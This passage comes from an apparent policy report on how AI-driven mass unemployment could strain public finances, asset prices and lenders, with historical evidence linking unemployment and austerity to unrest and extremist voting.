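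Korinek and Lockwood propose relying more on consumption taxes as labor's share of income falls. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, because people pay it whenever they spend, wherever the money came from. It also does not discourage saving. The rate would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all US taxes.

A tax on consumption can raise revenue too slowly during a crisis. If owners spent only 20 percent of their extra profit (15.6 percent of national income), as in Imas's model, a tax taking a fifth of that spending would raise about 0.6 percent of national income that year. The rest of the revenue would arrive only when owners or their heirs spent the money. A government that needed to pay benefits immediately would have to tax profit or wealth directly, or borrow.

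Taxing capital directly is harder than the arithmetic suggests, even if owners accept higher rates, because much of the income escapes tax. Dynan and colleagues reach their 15 percent figure by assuming that half of the extra capital income comes from new investments, which are taxed at only about 10 percent because of generous deductions. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, and is taxed at 28 percent. The average is 19 percent, which they reduce to 15 percent to allow for evasion. High investment also does not guarantee high tax receipts. US corporate tax revenue fell by 24 percent in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

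Much of the gain from AI may also come as rising share prices. In the United States, owners owe no tax on those gains until they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains made before they inherited. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid only 0.2 percent of their wealth in individual income tax each year from 2023 to 2025. A wealth tax would apply to unsold shares, but the government would have to value them, and some owners would leave.

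When one country raises its tax rate, companies may also invest elsewhere or shift profits to a subsidiary abroad, and small countries are the most exposed. The global minimum tax, an international agreement to limit tax competition between countries, should help, but Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues consider its enforcement uncertain.

Some income is easier to tax because the asset that produces it cannot move or because the income exceeds what the owner needed to justify investing. Economists call such income a rent. Land and radio spectrum are the standard examples, and Korinek and Lockwood add unique datasets and monopoly profits. A tax on pure rents does not discourage investment, but in practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns that windfall profits are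 hard to capture under today's tax system and that any revenue may be years away.

Governments could also own shares in companies. Dynan and colleagues note that companies shift profits to increase what their shareholders receive, so a government that held shares would benefit too. But it would have to acquire them before share prices reflected most of the gains.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is more optimistic about changing the tax system, since most wealthy countries already have VAT and taxes on dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He is more worried about the displaced workers and about whether people would still see the economic system as legitimate. Existing taxes give governments a starting point, but the rates in the worked example are much higher than current tax rates on capital, and few countries could raise their rates that far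 alone.

### Borrowing through the transition

Borrowing makes sense if unemployment is temporary or if the gains from AI arrive later than the layoffs. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, output is about 9 percent higher after ten years and 35 percent higher after thirty. A government could borrow during the first decade and repay the debt later, when the economy is larger.

The government could borrow the 7.8 percent of national income still not covered after existing taxes on profit. If it did this every year for ten years, starting from the current US debt level of 101 percent of GDP, its final debt as a share of GDP would depend on the difference between the interest rate and the economy's growth rate.

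| Interest rate minus growth rate | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| −2 points | 154% |
| 0 | 179% |
| +2 points | 209% |

If the two rates were equal, debt would rise in ten years to roughly the level that official projections show in thirty. These figures leave out the deficit the United States already runs, which was $1,799 billion in the first ten months of fiscal 2026. Net interest over the same period was $931 billion, more than the government spent on national defense and equal to 21 percent of its receipts.

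Faster growth would not necessarily make the debt easier to carry. The Congressional Budget Office expects interest rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does, because companies would compete for funds to invest. Once the government had refinanced all its debt, each extra percentage point of interest would cost about 1 percent of GDP a year at today's debt level and 1.8 percent if debt were 179 percent of GDP. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, rates are high during the investment boom and fall afterward, so borrowing would be most expensive early in the transition, when many displaced workers might first need support.

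In a depression, interest rates would probably be low, but so would output. A 13 percent fall in GDP would by itself raise a debt of 101 percent of GDP to 116 percent. Low rates would help only as long as lenders trusted the government to repay. Small countries usually pay higher interest rates than large ones, and those with heavy debts could lose that trust sooner.

In an automated economy, the government would most likely borrow from the owners who receive the extra profit. If these owners saved more than companies wanted to invest, they might buy government bonds at fairly low interest rates. The government would then owe them interest on money it could have taxed instead of borrowed.

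If unemployment stayed near 30 percent, borrowing would only delay the tax increase. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes a government that promises everyone an income but taxes incomes at only 15 percent. That government runs deficits every year while the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, and its debt grows without limit. In the same model, governments that tax enough remain solvent and build up public wealth.

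## Stock prices, house prices and debts

The argument's fourth premise, that asset prices fall, is less certain than the premises about spending and taxes. Layoffs reduce companies' wage bills as well as their customers' incomes, so share prices could rise or fall. House prices and the repayment of household debts depend more directly on wages.

### What determines the price of an asset

A buyer pays for an asset because of the income it will bring later. The price depends on how much income buyers expect, how heavily they discount income that arrives in the future, and how likely they think they are to lose the asset. If profit grows at a steady rate *g* and buyers require a return of *r*, then

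price = profit / (*r* − *g*)

Profit here means next year's profit after tax, all of which goes to the owners. The required return is the interest rate on a safe bond plus a premium for risk.

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods a year and keeps $10 as profit. With *r* − *g* at 4 percent, the company is worth 10/0.04, or $250. AI then lets it replace workers, which raises its profit from 10 to 12 cents per dollar of sales. Mass unemployment cuts its sales by 10 percent, to $90. Profit is now $10.80, 8 percent higher than before. But if *r* − *g* rises to 5 percent because investors expect slower growth or demand more compensation for risk, the company is worth only 10.80/0.05, or $216, about 14 percent less than before.

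| *r* − *g* after the layoffs | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $360 | +44% |
| 4% | $270 | +8% |
| 4.32% | $250 | None |
| 5% | $216 | −14% |
| 6% | $180 | −28% |

A rise of a third of a percentage point in *r* − *g* is enough to cancel the gain in profit. In a slump, the central bank would probably cut interest rates, which would lower *r*, but fear would raise the risk premium and weak sales would lower *g*. Overall, *r* − *g* could rise or fall.

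The risk of losing the asset has a similar effect. If investors see a 1 percent chance each year that a government will seize the company or that unrest will destroy it, they need a return about 1 percentage point higher. That alone would raise *r* − *g* from 4 to 5 percent and cut the price by a fifth.

Taxes reduce the profit that owners keep. In the earlier fiscal example, if output did not change, a tax on all profit would have to rise from 15 to 29 percent to pay for mass unemployment. After-tax profit would still be 16 percent higher than before the layoffs, because so much income would have moved from wages to profit. If output fell by 13 percent, the tax rate would have to be 38 percent, and after-tax profit would be 22 percent lower than before the layoffs. If *r* − *g* did not change, share prices would move by the same percentages as after-tax profit.

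US share prices were unusually sensitive to changes in *r* − *g* in early 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* put the ratio of share prices to earnings at about 40, higher than in 1929 and exceeded only around 2000. In the formula, a ratio of 40 corresponds to an *r* − *g* of 2.5 percent. A rise to 3.5 percent would cut prices by 29 percent, while a rise from 4 to 5 percent would cut them by 20 percent.

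Lower share prices would also reduce spending, though by much less than lost wages would. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, and the Economic Policy Institute uses a standard estimate that they spend 2 cents less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If the ratio fell to 30 entirely through lower prices, households would lose $10 trillion and cut spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. By the same method, the 38 percent fall in CitriniResearch's scenario would cut spending by about 1 percent of GDP. In the earlier example of 30 percent unemployment, lost wages cut spending by 8.4 percent of national income, even with benefits. Losing a dollar of housing wealth reduces spending two or three times as much as losing a dollar of stock wealth.

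### Why capital keeps its value in Fornaro and Wolf's slump

In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, output falls by 7 percent, but the total value of capital does not change. That value is

value of capital = capital income / (*r* + *δ*)

where *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. This is close to the formula for share prices. A machine that wears out at 15 percent a year brings in 15 percent less income each year, so its *g* is −15 percent, and *r* − *g* becomes *r* + *δ*.

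Owners earn 40 both before and after automation, because their larger share of income offsets the fall in output. With the real interest rate fixed at 5.5 percent, capital is worth 40/0.205, or about 195, in both cases.

But owners miss a gain. If the central bank kept everyone employed, output would eventually rise from 100 to 110, and owners would receive 43 percent of it, or about 47. At the same interest rate, capital would be worth 231, or 18 percent more than at the start. It would be worth even more if the natural interest rate ended lower, as it does in the paper's example.

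The result applies better to equipment and buildings than to the stock market. Everyone in the model foresees the future correctly, so there is no risk premium to rise in a panic, and competition leaves firms with only a normal return on their capital. Actual share prices also reflect expected growth and profits from market power, which investors can suddenly reassess. Because those profits lie further in the future, their value is more sensitive to the required return than the value of short-lived equipment is. By the formulas alone, a rise of two percentage points in *r* would reduce the value of the capital in Fornaro and Wolf's model by 9 percent, but it would cut a share price by a third if *r* − *g* started at 4 percent.

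### Caballero's model of an AI boom

A shift of income from workers to owners could even support high asset prices. In Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero also assumes that workers spend all their wages and that owners save more of their income as they grow richer. More saving means that owners accept a lower return. In the long run, the real interest rate is

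*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *W* is owners' wealth, *ρ* is their impatience to consume, and *θ* is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. For example, if *ρ* is 6 percent and *θW* is 0.5, the interest rate is 4 percent. If wealth doubles, *θW* becomes 1 and the rate falls to 3 percent. An asset that pays $3 a year forever would then be worth $100 instead of $75.

AI matters in the model because it delays diminishing returns. Normally, each additional machine earns less than the last because the number of workers is fixed. AI capital does workers' tasks, so a company can add labor as it adds machines, and the return on capital stays level. While the return is level, a unit of AI capital earns exactly the wages of the work it replaces. Returns fall again only when AI runs into limits such as the supply of data or electricity.

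While returns stay level, growing wealth keeps lowering the return that owners require. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. One has little capital and little AI, and the other has a lot of both and a lower interest rate. If the capital stock is above a threshold between the two, investment continues until the economy reaches the high-capital state. Otherwise, the economy goes back to the low-capital state.

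Investors who priced assets correctly would never take the economy from the low state to the high one. The move requires them to be too optimistic for a time. If they believe AI capital earns more than it does, they bid its price above the cost of building it, and firms build more. Their extra optimism, *x*, then fades as actual returns fail to confirm it:

*x* after *t* years = *x*₀ / (1 + *ht*)

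Here *x*₀ is the initial optimism and *h* is the initial speed of learning. If investors start out expecting 4 percentage points of extra return and *h* is 0.25, they still expect 2 points after four years and 1 point after twelve.

The boom continues only while optimism is above a minimum. This minimum is constant until firms start to deploy AI, then declines to zero as capital approaches the threshold. If optimism drops below the minimum before capital reaches the threshold, prices crash, firms stop replacing worn-out capital, and the economy returns to the low state. If capital reaches the threshold first, prices still fall, but the data centers remain and the economy continues to the high state. A loss of confidence that would end the transition early on can therefore do little lasting damage a few years later.

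In the first version of Caballero's paper, from January 2026, investors who all expected a boom could be right, because high prices led to the investment that justified them. But a loss of confidence partway through could cause a self-fulfilling crash. In the revised version, high prices during the transition are a mistake that investors must eventually correct, even if the boom leaves the economy permanently richer. The required return fell as owners grew wealthier in the January version, whereas in the revision the interest rate rises during the boom and is lower only afterward.

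Caballero's model shows that a falling labor share need not reduce asset prices if demand holds up. But everyone in the model has a job, so it does not show that asset prices would withstand mass unemployment. Wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails, and owners bear the losses when prices correct. Savings are also always invested, unlike in Fornaro and Wolf's slump. The model's numerical examples are illustrations and do not estimate how long optimism would have to last.

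### Interest rates and expectations of advanced AI

Economic theory gives reasons for expected progress in AI to raise real interest rates and reasons for it to lower them. Caballero's model contains both in one equation:

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of owners' consumption − desire to hold wealth

People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now, so they need a higher return to persuade them to save. If owners expected their consumption to grow by 5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the real interest rate would be 3 percentage points higher, other things equal. The last term grows with owners' consumption, so a richer group of owners lowers the rate. Rates would tend to be high while growth was fast and fall once it slowed, as the natural rate does in Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case.

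High interest rates during an AI boom could greatly reduce the value of some assets but not others, even without any unemployment. If *r* rose by 3 points, a company whose profits also grew 3 points faster would be worth about as much as before, because *r* − *g* would not change. Any immediate jump in profit would raise its price. For a company with no share in the growth, *r* − *g* would rise from 4 to 7 percent, and the company would lose 43 percent of its value. A bond paying $4 a year forever would also fall by 43 percent, from $100 to $57.

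So far, bond yields have moved in the opposite direction on AI news. Caballero cites Andrews and Farboodi (2025), who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI model releases. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fall too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Caballero sees this as consistent with a future in which wealthy owners save more and interest rates are lower. But yields would also fall if investors bought safe bonds because they feared job losses or a more dangerous world.

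The level of yields also gives little sign that investors expect explosive growth. The starting point for the Federal Reserve's 2026 bank stress test implies a ten-year Treasury yield of about 4.1 percent, or roughly 2 percent after inflation if the Fed meets its 2 percent target. If most investors expected growth to be several percentage points faster for the next decade, real yields would probably be higher, unless a stronger desire to save offset the effect. High share prices and moderate yields together fit the view that AI will bring large profits and plentiful savings, but they also fit ordinary overoptimism about technology shares.

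### From layoffs to private credit and life insurers

When an asset falls in value, the losses can spread to lenders if its owner borrowed to buy it. The Economic Policy Institute contrasts the crashes of 2001 and 2008. Companies in the internet boom had raised most of their outside money by selling shares, so when they failed, shareholders lost wealth but the damage mostly did not spread further. In the housing boom, buyers and builders had borrowed against houses. When prices fell, unpaid debts weakened lenders, and then the institutions that had lent to them.

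The institute found early in 2026 that companies were paying for most AI investment out of their profits, which would limit the damage from a crash. That finding is less reassuring now because the building boom pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow by late October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026).

In CitriniResearch's scenario, software companies' debts fail first. Private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, grows from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion in 2026. Much of it pays for buyouts of software companies, on the assumption that their customers will keep renewing subscriptions. Many of these companies charge per user, so repayment depends indirectly on their customers continuing to employ office workers. The essay's main example is Zendesk, a maker of customer-service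 software that private equity firms bought in 2022 for $10.2 billion, with $5 billion of debt. In the scenario, AI takes over customer service, Zendesk breaches its loan terms in 2027, and lenders value the debt at 58 cents on the dollar.

Private credit funds can normally wait out such losses because their investors have committed money for seven to ten years. But several large fund managers also own life insurers. Apollo owns Athene, for example, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. The insurers sell annuities, savings contracts that provide retirement income, and invest some of the proceeds in loans their parent companies arrange. When the software loans default in the story, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against such assets, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Some have also passed risks to affiliated reinsurers in Bermuda or the Cayman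 Islands, so nobody can tell who will bear the losses.

Based on the essay's figures, losses on software loans alone would probably not cause a crisis. Fund managers in the story report that software makes up 7 to 13 percent of their assets. If the higher figure applied to the whole $2.5 trillion market, and every software loan fell to 58 cents on the dollar, the loss would be about $137 billion. An insurer with $100 of assets, $8 of capital and $30 of private credit, 13 percent of it in software, would lose about $1.60. That is a fifth of its capital, a serious loss that the insurer could survive.

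Defaults on software loans would be more dangerous if loans to other businesses failed too. With 30 percent unemployment, many borrowers outside software would lose sales, and funds would have fewer sound loans to offset the bad ones. Uncertainty about who held the losses could also make lenders stop lending to healthy insurers. Trouble could plausibly start in the software sector, but the size of the crisis would depend on the rest of the economy.

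### Mortgages, houses and other debts

CitriniResearch is more worried about the $13 trillion US mortgage market. In 2008, many borrowers could not afford their loans from the start. The borrowers in the 2028 scenario have excellent credit scores and made 20 percent down payments, but they borrowed expecting to keep earning professional salaries. At first, they keep up their payments by draining savings, withdrawing retirement money, and borrowing on credit cards and against their homes. In the year to June 2028, house prices fall 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin. Missed payments are rising in cities like these but remain well below their 2008 level.

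The delay is realistic, since Danish households with more savings cut their spending less after a job loss. The strain on people who find worse jobs is realistic too. When CitriniResearch's product manager becomes an Uber driver, her monthly pay before tax falls from $15,000 to $3,750, so a $3,000 mortgage payment would take up 80 percent of her pay instead of 20 percent.

But lenders don't always lose money when a borrower can't pay. Someone who bought a $500,000 house with a $400,000 loan can sell it and repay the debt if the price hasn't fallen too far. With selling costs of 6 percent, the sale covers the loan until the price has fallen by about 15 percent. After San Francisco's 11 percent fall, the seller would still have about $18,000 left. After a 30 percent fall, the sale would raise $329,000, and the lender would lose up to 18 percent of the loan. People who bought earlier usually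 owe less, so prices would have to fall further before their lenders lost money. Large losses on good mortgages therefore require both widespread loss of income and a steep fall in house prices.

Mass unemployment could produce both. If many owners who had lost their jobs sold at once, they would push prices down, and other owners could no longer repay their debts by selling. Lower interest rates would help buyers who still had jobs, but banks would still refuse mortgages to people without an income.

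For a rough estimate of the losses, suppose that people who lose their jobs owe 26 percent of mortgage debt, matching the rise in unemployment from 4 to 30 percent, and that half of them default. Suppose also that each of their loans equals 80 percent of the original house price. Lenders would then lose about $300 billion if house prices fell by 30 percent, and about $700 billion if they fell by 50 percent. These estimates are probably too high for a given fall in prices, because many borrowers have paid off more of their loans. Fannie Mae and other guarantors also cover many mortgages, so banks would bear only part of the loss.

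Losses on consumer credit would probably come sooner than losses on mortgages, because people usually try to keep their homes before they worry about their card balances. A credit card lender also has no house to sell when a borrower stops paying, so it can recover something only if the borrower finds other income.

Demand for office buildings depends on employment because companies with fewer office workers need less space. Long leases delay the loss of rent, but tenants can move somewhere smaller when their leases expire. If a building loses 39 percent of its value, selling it would raise just enough, before selling costs, to repay a loan for 60 percent of the original price, but not one for 70 percent. Data centers are also commercial property, and AI increases demand for them, so an average for all commercial property could hide large losses on offices.

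### What the bank stress test covers

The Federal Reserve (2026) tests each year whether large US banks could survive a severe recession. Its 2026 test assumes about the same peak in unemployment as CitriniResearch's scenario, but much larger falls in asset prices:

| | Federal Reserve's 2026 test | CitriniResearch, by June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10.2% |
| Share prices | −58% | −38% |
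| House prices | −30% | −8% to −11% in three cities |
| Commercial property prices | −39% | Not given |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Falls to 2.3% | Falls to 3.2% |

The 32 banks in the test lose nearly $708 billion. Their main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with the banks' assets weighted for risk, falls from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, still above the 4.5 percent minimum, and recovers to 12.7 percent by the end of the nine-quarter test. If the test is accurate, large banks could withstand the events in CitriniResearch's scenario, even if share prices fell by the 57 percent that CitriniResearch fears would follow a mortgage crisis. The test does not cover life insurers or private credit funds, where the financial crisis in the scenario begins.

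The stress test does not show that banks would survive 30 percent unemployment. In the test, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points and banks' capital ratio falls by 1.6 points. If the ratio fell in proportion, a 26-point rise in unemployment would lower it to about 5.2 percent, slightly above the minimum. The actual ratio would probably be lower. Earnings absorb part of banks' losses in the test, but they would not grow with unemployment. Mortgage losses also accelerate once falling house prices have wiped out borrowers' equity, and high unemployment could last for years beyond the period the test covers.

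The test assumes that real GDP falls by 4.6 percent, which is less than the 7.8 percent in the 2025 test but still closer to a mild depression than to successful automation. In an automated economy, GDP could rise along with unemployment, and banks would earn more from growing companies while losing money on households. Interest rates might also stay higher than in the test, which would increase banks' interest income but reduce the value of the bonds they own.

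Regulators could test a scenario of that kind. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, that the Federal Reserve had voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its stress test scenarios every year. It will also average results over two years, which makes capital requirements steadier but slower to reflect a sudden worsening in results.

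### Which assets could rise and which could fall

A wave of layoffs from automation could increase the value of some assets and destroy the value of others. The table shows the direction each asset's value would most likely move, depending on whether total spending keeps up with what the economy can produce.

| Asset | If spending keeps up | If spending falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI suppliers and data centers | Rise, unless prices already assume more growth | May rise at first, then fall if customers cut investment |
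| Shares in companies that cut labor costs and keep their customers | Rise | Uncertain, because margins widen but investors may demand a higher return |
| Shares in companies that sell mainly to wage earners | Fall, unless lower prices or transfers sustain sales | Fall |
| Long-term government bonds | Fall while growth pushes up interest rates | Rise if the central bank cuts rates and lenders still trust the government |
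| Land and homes that wealthy buyers want | Rise | Uncertain |
| Homes in areas with many displaced workers | Fall | Fall further |
| Mortgages | Small losses while owners can sell | Large losses if house prices fall steeply |
| Credit card debt, office buildings and loans to vulnerable software companies | Fall | Fall further |

Prices are most likely to fall for homes and debts that depend on wages, and least likely to fall for shares in companies that profit from automation. A stock market index could reach a record while house prices fell in the cities that had lost the most jobs. The index would then be a poor measure of the financial health of households and their lenders.

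Government support would change the outlook for homeowners and lenders more than for shareholders. Benefits that let people keep paying their mortgages and rent would protect lenders and neighboring homeowners as well as the recipients. The taxes to fund those benefits would reduce after-tax profit, but shareholders could still gain if the benefits prevented a deeper fall in sales or a rise in the return investors demand.

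## What unemployment does to votes, unrest and the survival of governments

Riots, votes for extremist parties, the fall of a government and the fall of a democracy all count as political disorder, but any of them can happen without the others. Voters who have lost their jobs may replace the government at the next election, as democracy is meant to allow. A riot can leave the government in place, and a democracy can end while most of the unemployed stay at home. These outcomes also affect everyone else differently. A new government may raise taxes on people who still have jobs or live on capital, while a dictatorship can take their property and freedom.

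Researchers know most about how unemployment affects votes, because they can compare hundreds of districts in each election. Few democracies have collapsed during mass unemployment, so the evidence on collapse comes from a handful of cases, each with several possible causes.

### Riots, and why they may not happen

In 1830, farm laborers in England began smashing threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. The attacks became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines, and found that those parishes were about twice as likely to have riots. Farmers who bought machines might also have been harsher employers, so the economists used the share of heavy soil in each parish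 to capture differences in adoption unrelated to local labor relations. They again found that the machines led to riots. This supports a causal claim, provided that soil affected rioting only through the machines.

Laborers rioted less where they could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer. Threshing machines let farms process the same grain with fewer people, so the riots are a closer precedent for automation than anything in the 1930s.

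Government budgets also matter. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) studied unrest in Europe from 1919 to 2008, including demonstrations, riots, general strikes and attempted revolutions. Unrest increased when governments cut spending, but tax increases had only small effects. Recessions could have caused both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for the business cycle and looked separately at cuts that governments had chosen to make. They concluded that downturns did not explain the pattern. The link appears only in democracies, possibly because protest is more dangerous elsewhere.

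In the earlier fiscal example, 30 percent unemployment worsened the budget by about 10 percent of national income. On this evidence, a government that closed the gap by cutting benefits and services would face more unrest than one that raised taxes.

Long unemployment can also leave people too discouraged to protest. Marienthal, a factory village near Vienna, lost its textile mill at the start of the Depression, and about three-quarters of its families came to depend on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village for *Marienthal* (1933) through family visits, time diaries and measurements of walking speed. Despite having far more free time, people dropped newspaper subscriptions, left political organizations and borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library, which had stopped charging. The researchers classed about 70 percent of families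 as resigned, meaning that they kept the household going but no longer made plans.

Marienthal was a single village with no comparison group, so the study can't show how common this reaction was. The Swing rioters may have reacted differently because they still lived among the farmers who were replacing them and could threaten those farmers' property. In Marienthal the mill had closed, and the unemployed had nobody nearby to bargain with.

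### Who voted for the Nazis

Germany is the usual example of mass unemployment leading to dictatorship. Between 1928 and 1932, the number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent to 37 percent. However, most unemployed Germans did not vote for the Nazis.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimates how each occupational group voted in 681 areas covering almost all of Germany. The ballot was secret, so the only data available were each area's vote totals and the number of people in each group. A simple correlation between unemployment and Nazi votes could be misleading, because the Nazi voters in areas with high unemployment might have been people with jobs.

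An area's totals do limit how each group could have voted. Suppose an area had 1,000 voters, 900 of them self-employed, and 600 voted for the Nazis. At most 100 of those votes could have come from people who were not self-employed, so at least 500 came from the self-employed. King and colleagues calculated these limits for every area and used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them.

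Research on voting in Weimar Germany found that the unemployed supported the Nazis less than the average voter did. In Catholic areas the unemployed turned especially to the Communists, and in Protestant areas to the Social Democrats as well. The strongest Nazi support came from people whom the Depression had made poorer but who were unlikely to lose their jobs, such as shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers and relatives helping in family businesses. Among self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment, the estimated Nazi share of the vote in July 1932 was above 90 percent.

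King and colleagues attribute this to what each party offered. The Communists' policies catered directly to the unemployed, while the Nazis promised to protect private property and revive small business. Estimates of how people changed their votes fit this account. The table shows the percentage of each group of 1930 voters in Protestant areas who voted Nazi in July 1932.

| Choice in 1930 | Low unemployment | Medium | High |
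|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Party | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Small parties or did not vote | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Far-right nationalists | 34 | 17 | 15 |
| Liberals | 26 | 13 | 22 |
| Social Democrats and Catholic parties | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Communists | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The unemployed made up 18 percent of the people in the study, so the Nazis could have reached their 31 percent of eligible voters without any unemployed support by winning 38 percent of everyone else.

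King and colleagues warn that no method can recover individual votes with certainty. They also had to use occupational data from the 1933 census for earlier elections. One result contradicts their explanation, because self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Catholic Center Party. But their main finding about the unemployed agrees with earlier research.

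### Budget cuts and a bank failure

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared changes in the Nazi vote across about a hundred cities and a thousand districts. The vote rose more in places that austerity hit harder, and cuts to health and welfare mattered most. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, roughly the gap between a typical place and one that was clearly worse hit, Nazi support was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

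Cities in deeper trouble may have cut spending more and also voted differently, so the researchers looked for cuts that resulted from decisions in Berlin. Some cities relied on national transfers much more than others. If the government reduced transfers by 20 percent, a city that got half its budget from them would lose 10 percent of its spending, while one that got a tenth would lose 2 percent. Using these differences gave a similar result, as did comparing neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were alike but fiscal policy differed. Together, these results are good evidence that austerity caused some of the Nazi gains.

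The same study found no consistent relationship between unemployment and Nazi votes. Higher unemployment was associated with more Nazi votes in the city data but fewer in most of the district estimates, which relied on statewide unemployment figures. Austerity had larger effects in places with many self-employed people and civil servants and few blue-collar workers, which fits the voting pattern that King and colleagues found.

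Bank failures had a similar effect, but only under certain conditions. Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed in July 1931 after a textile company defaulted on loans equal to 80 percent of the bank's equity. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) used the bank's branches and its links to 5,610 companies to identify the cities that depended on it. Incomes in those cities fell by 7.8 percentage points more than the average drop of 14 percent. The Nazi vote there rose by up to 2.9 percentage points more than elsewhere between September 1930 and July 1932. These cities had shown no unusual trend toward the Nazis before the collapse, so the bank's failure probably caused the difference.

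Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did similar damage to incomes, but Nazi votes did not surge in the cities that depended on it. Danatbank's well-known manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish. Newspapers singled him out, and Nazi propaganda used him to blame Jews for the crisis. In cities with a long history of anti-Semitism, Danatbank's presence added 6 points to the Nazi gain. *From Finance to Fascism* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also found that income losses from other causes raised the Nazi vote much less. Cities that lost about the same amount of income could therefore vote differently, depending on whom people blamed.

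These findings are compatible because mass unemployment coincided with cuts to public services, bank failures and falling incomes among people who still had work, and those people switched to the Nazis in the largest numbers. The bank's collapse explains only a small part of the party's rise, even in the cities it affected.

### The 1930s outside Germany

Most democracies that went through the Depression did not follow Germany. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. Votes for fascist and similar parties rose when the economy had shrunk over three years or more. A single bad year had no reliable effect. Communist parties gained much less from the Depression.

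The effect was modest. Where far-right parties already had votes, a fall of 12.7 percentage points in growth over three years was associated with a 1.75-point rise in their vote share. On this estimate, Germany's slump accounts for 4.7 points of the roughly 40-point rise in its far-right vote. The averages below, which exclude Germany, show that history made a larger difference.

| Countries | Rise in the extreme-right vote after 1929, in percentage points |
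|---|---|
| Democracies before 1914 | Less than 1.5 |
| Not democracies before 1914 | 5.9 |
| Defeated in the First World War | 8.1 |
| Neutral or victorious | 2.5 |

These results are correlations. De Bromhead and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which controls for fixed national differences, but they had no independent source of variation like the soil in the Swing study. They also measured economic growth instead of unemployment. In an automated economy, output could grow while unemployment rose, and their equation would then wrongly predict that extremist parties would lose support.

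The type of crisis also seems to matter. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied elections in 20 advanced economies over 140 years and, according to Doerr and colleagues, found that extremism increased after financial crises but not after ordinary recessions. This is also a correlation across countries, but it agrees with the evidence from Danatbank. AI layoffs might therefore be more dangerous politically if they also led to the mortgage and credit losses that CitriniResearch describes.

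### Robots, imports and votes

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots by combining the occupation that person would probably have had before automation with how fast robots were spreading. A person's current job would be a poor measure, because robots may already have pushed that person out of a factory and into a shop. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for their views on immigration and tradition.

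*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 grew more in US areas with more industrial robots. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not increased in the years before the election. The estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed, and the three states were so close that many other factors could also have decided the result.

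Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, examined areas that lost jobs to Chinese imports. To separate the effect of trade from local decline, they used only the rise in imports that came from China's own growth. Overall, affected districts became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Mainly white areas moved toward conservative Republicans, while areas where minorities were the majority moved toward liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both.

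These studies are stronger evidence of causation than comparisons between countries. But the displacement they examined was small relative to the national workforce, mostly affected manual workers, and happened in years when most people could still find jobs. The studies give good reason to expect displacement by AI to move votes away from the political center, though they cannot show how far votes would move at 30 percent unemployment or in which direction office workers would go.

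### How governments and democracies fall

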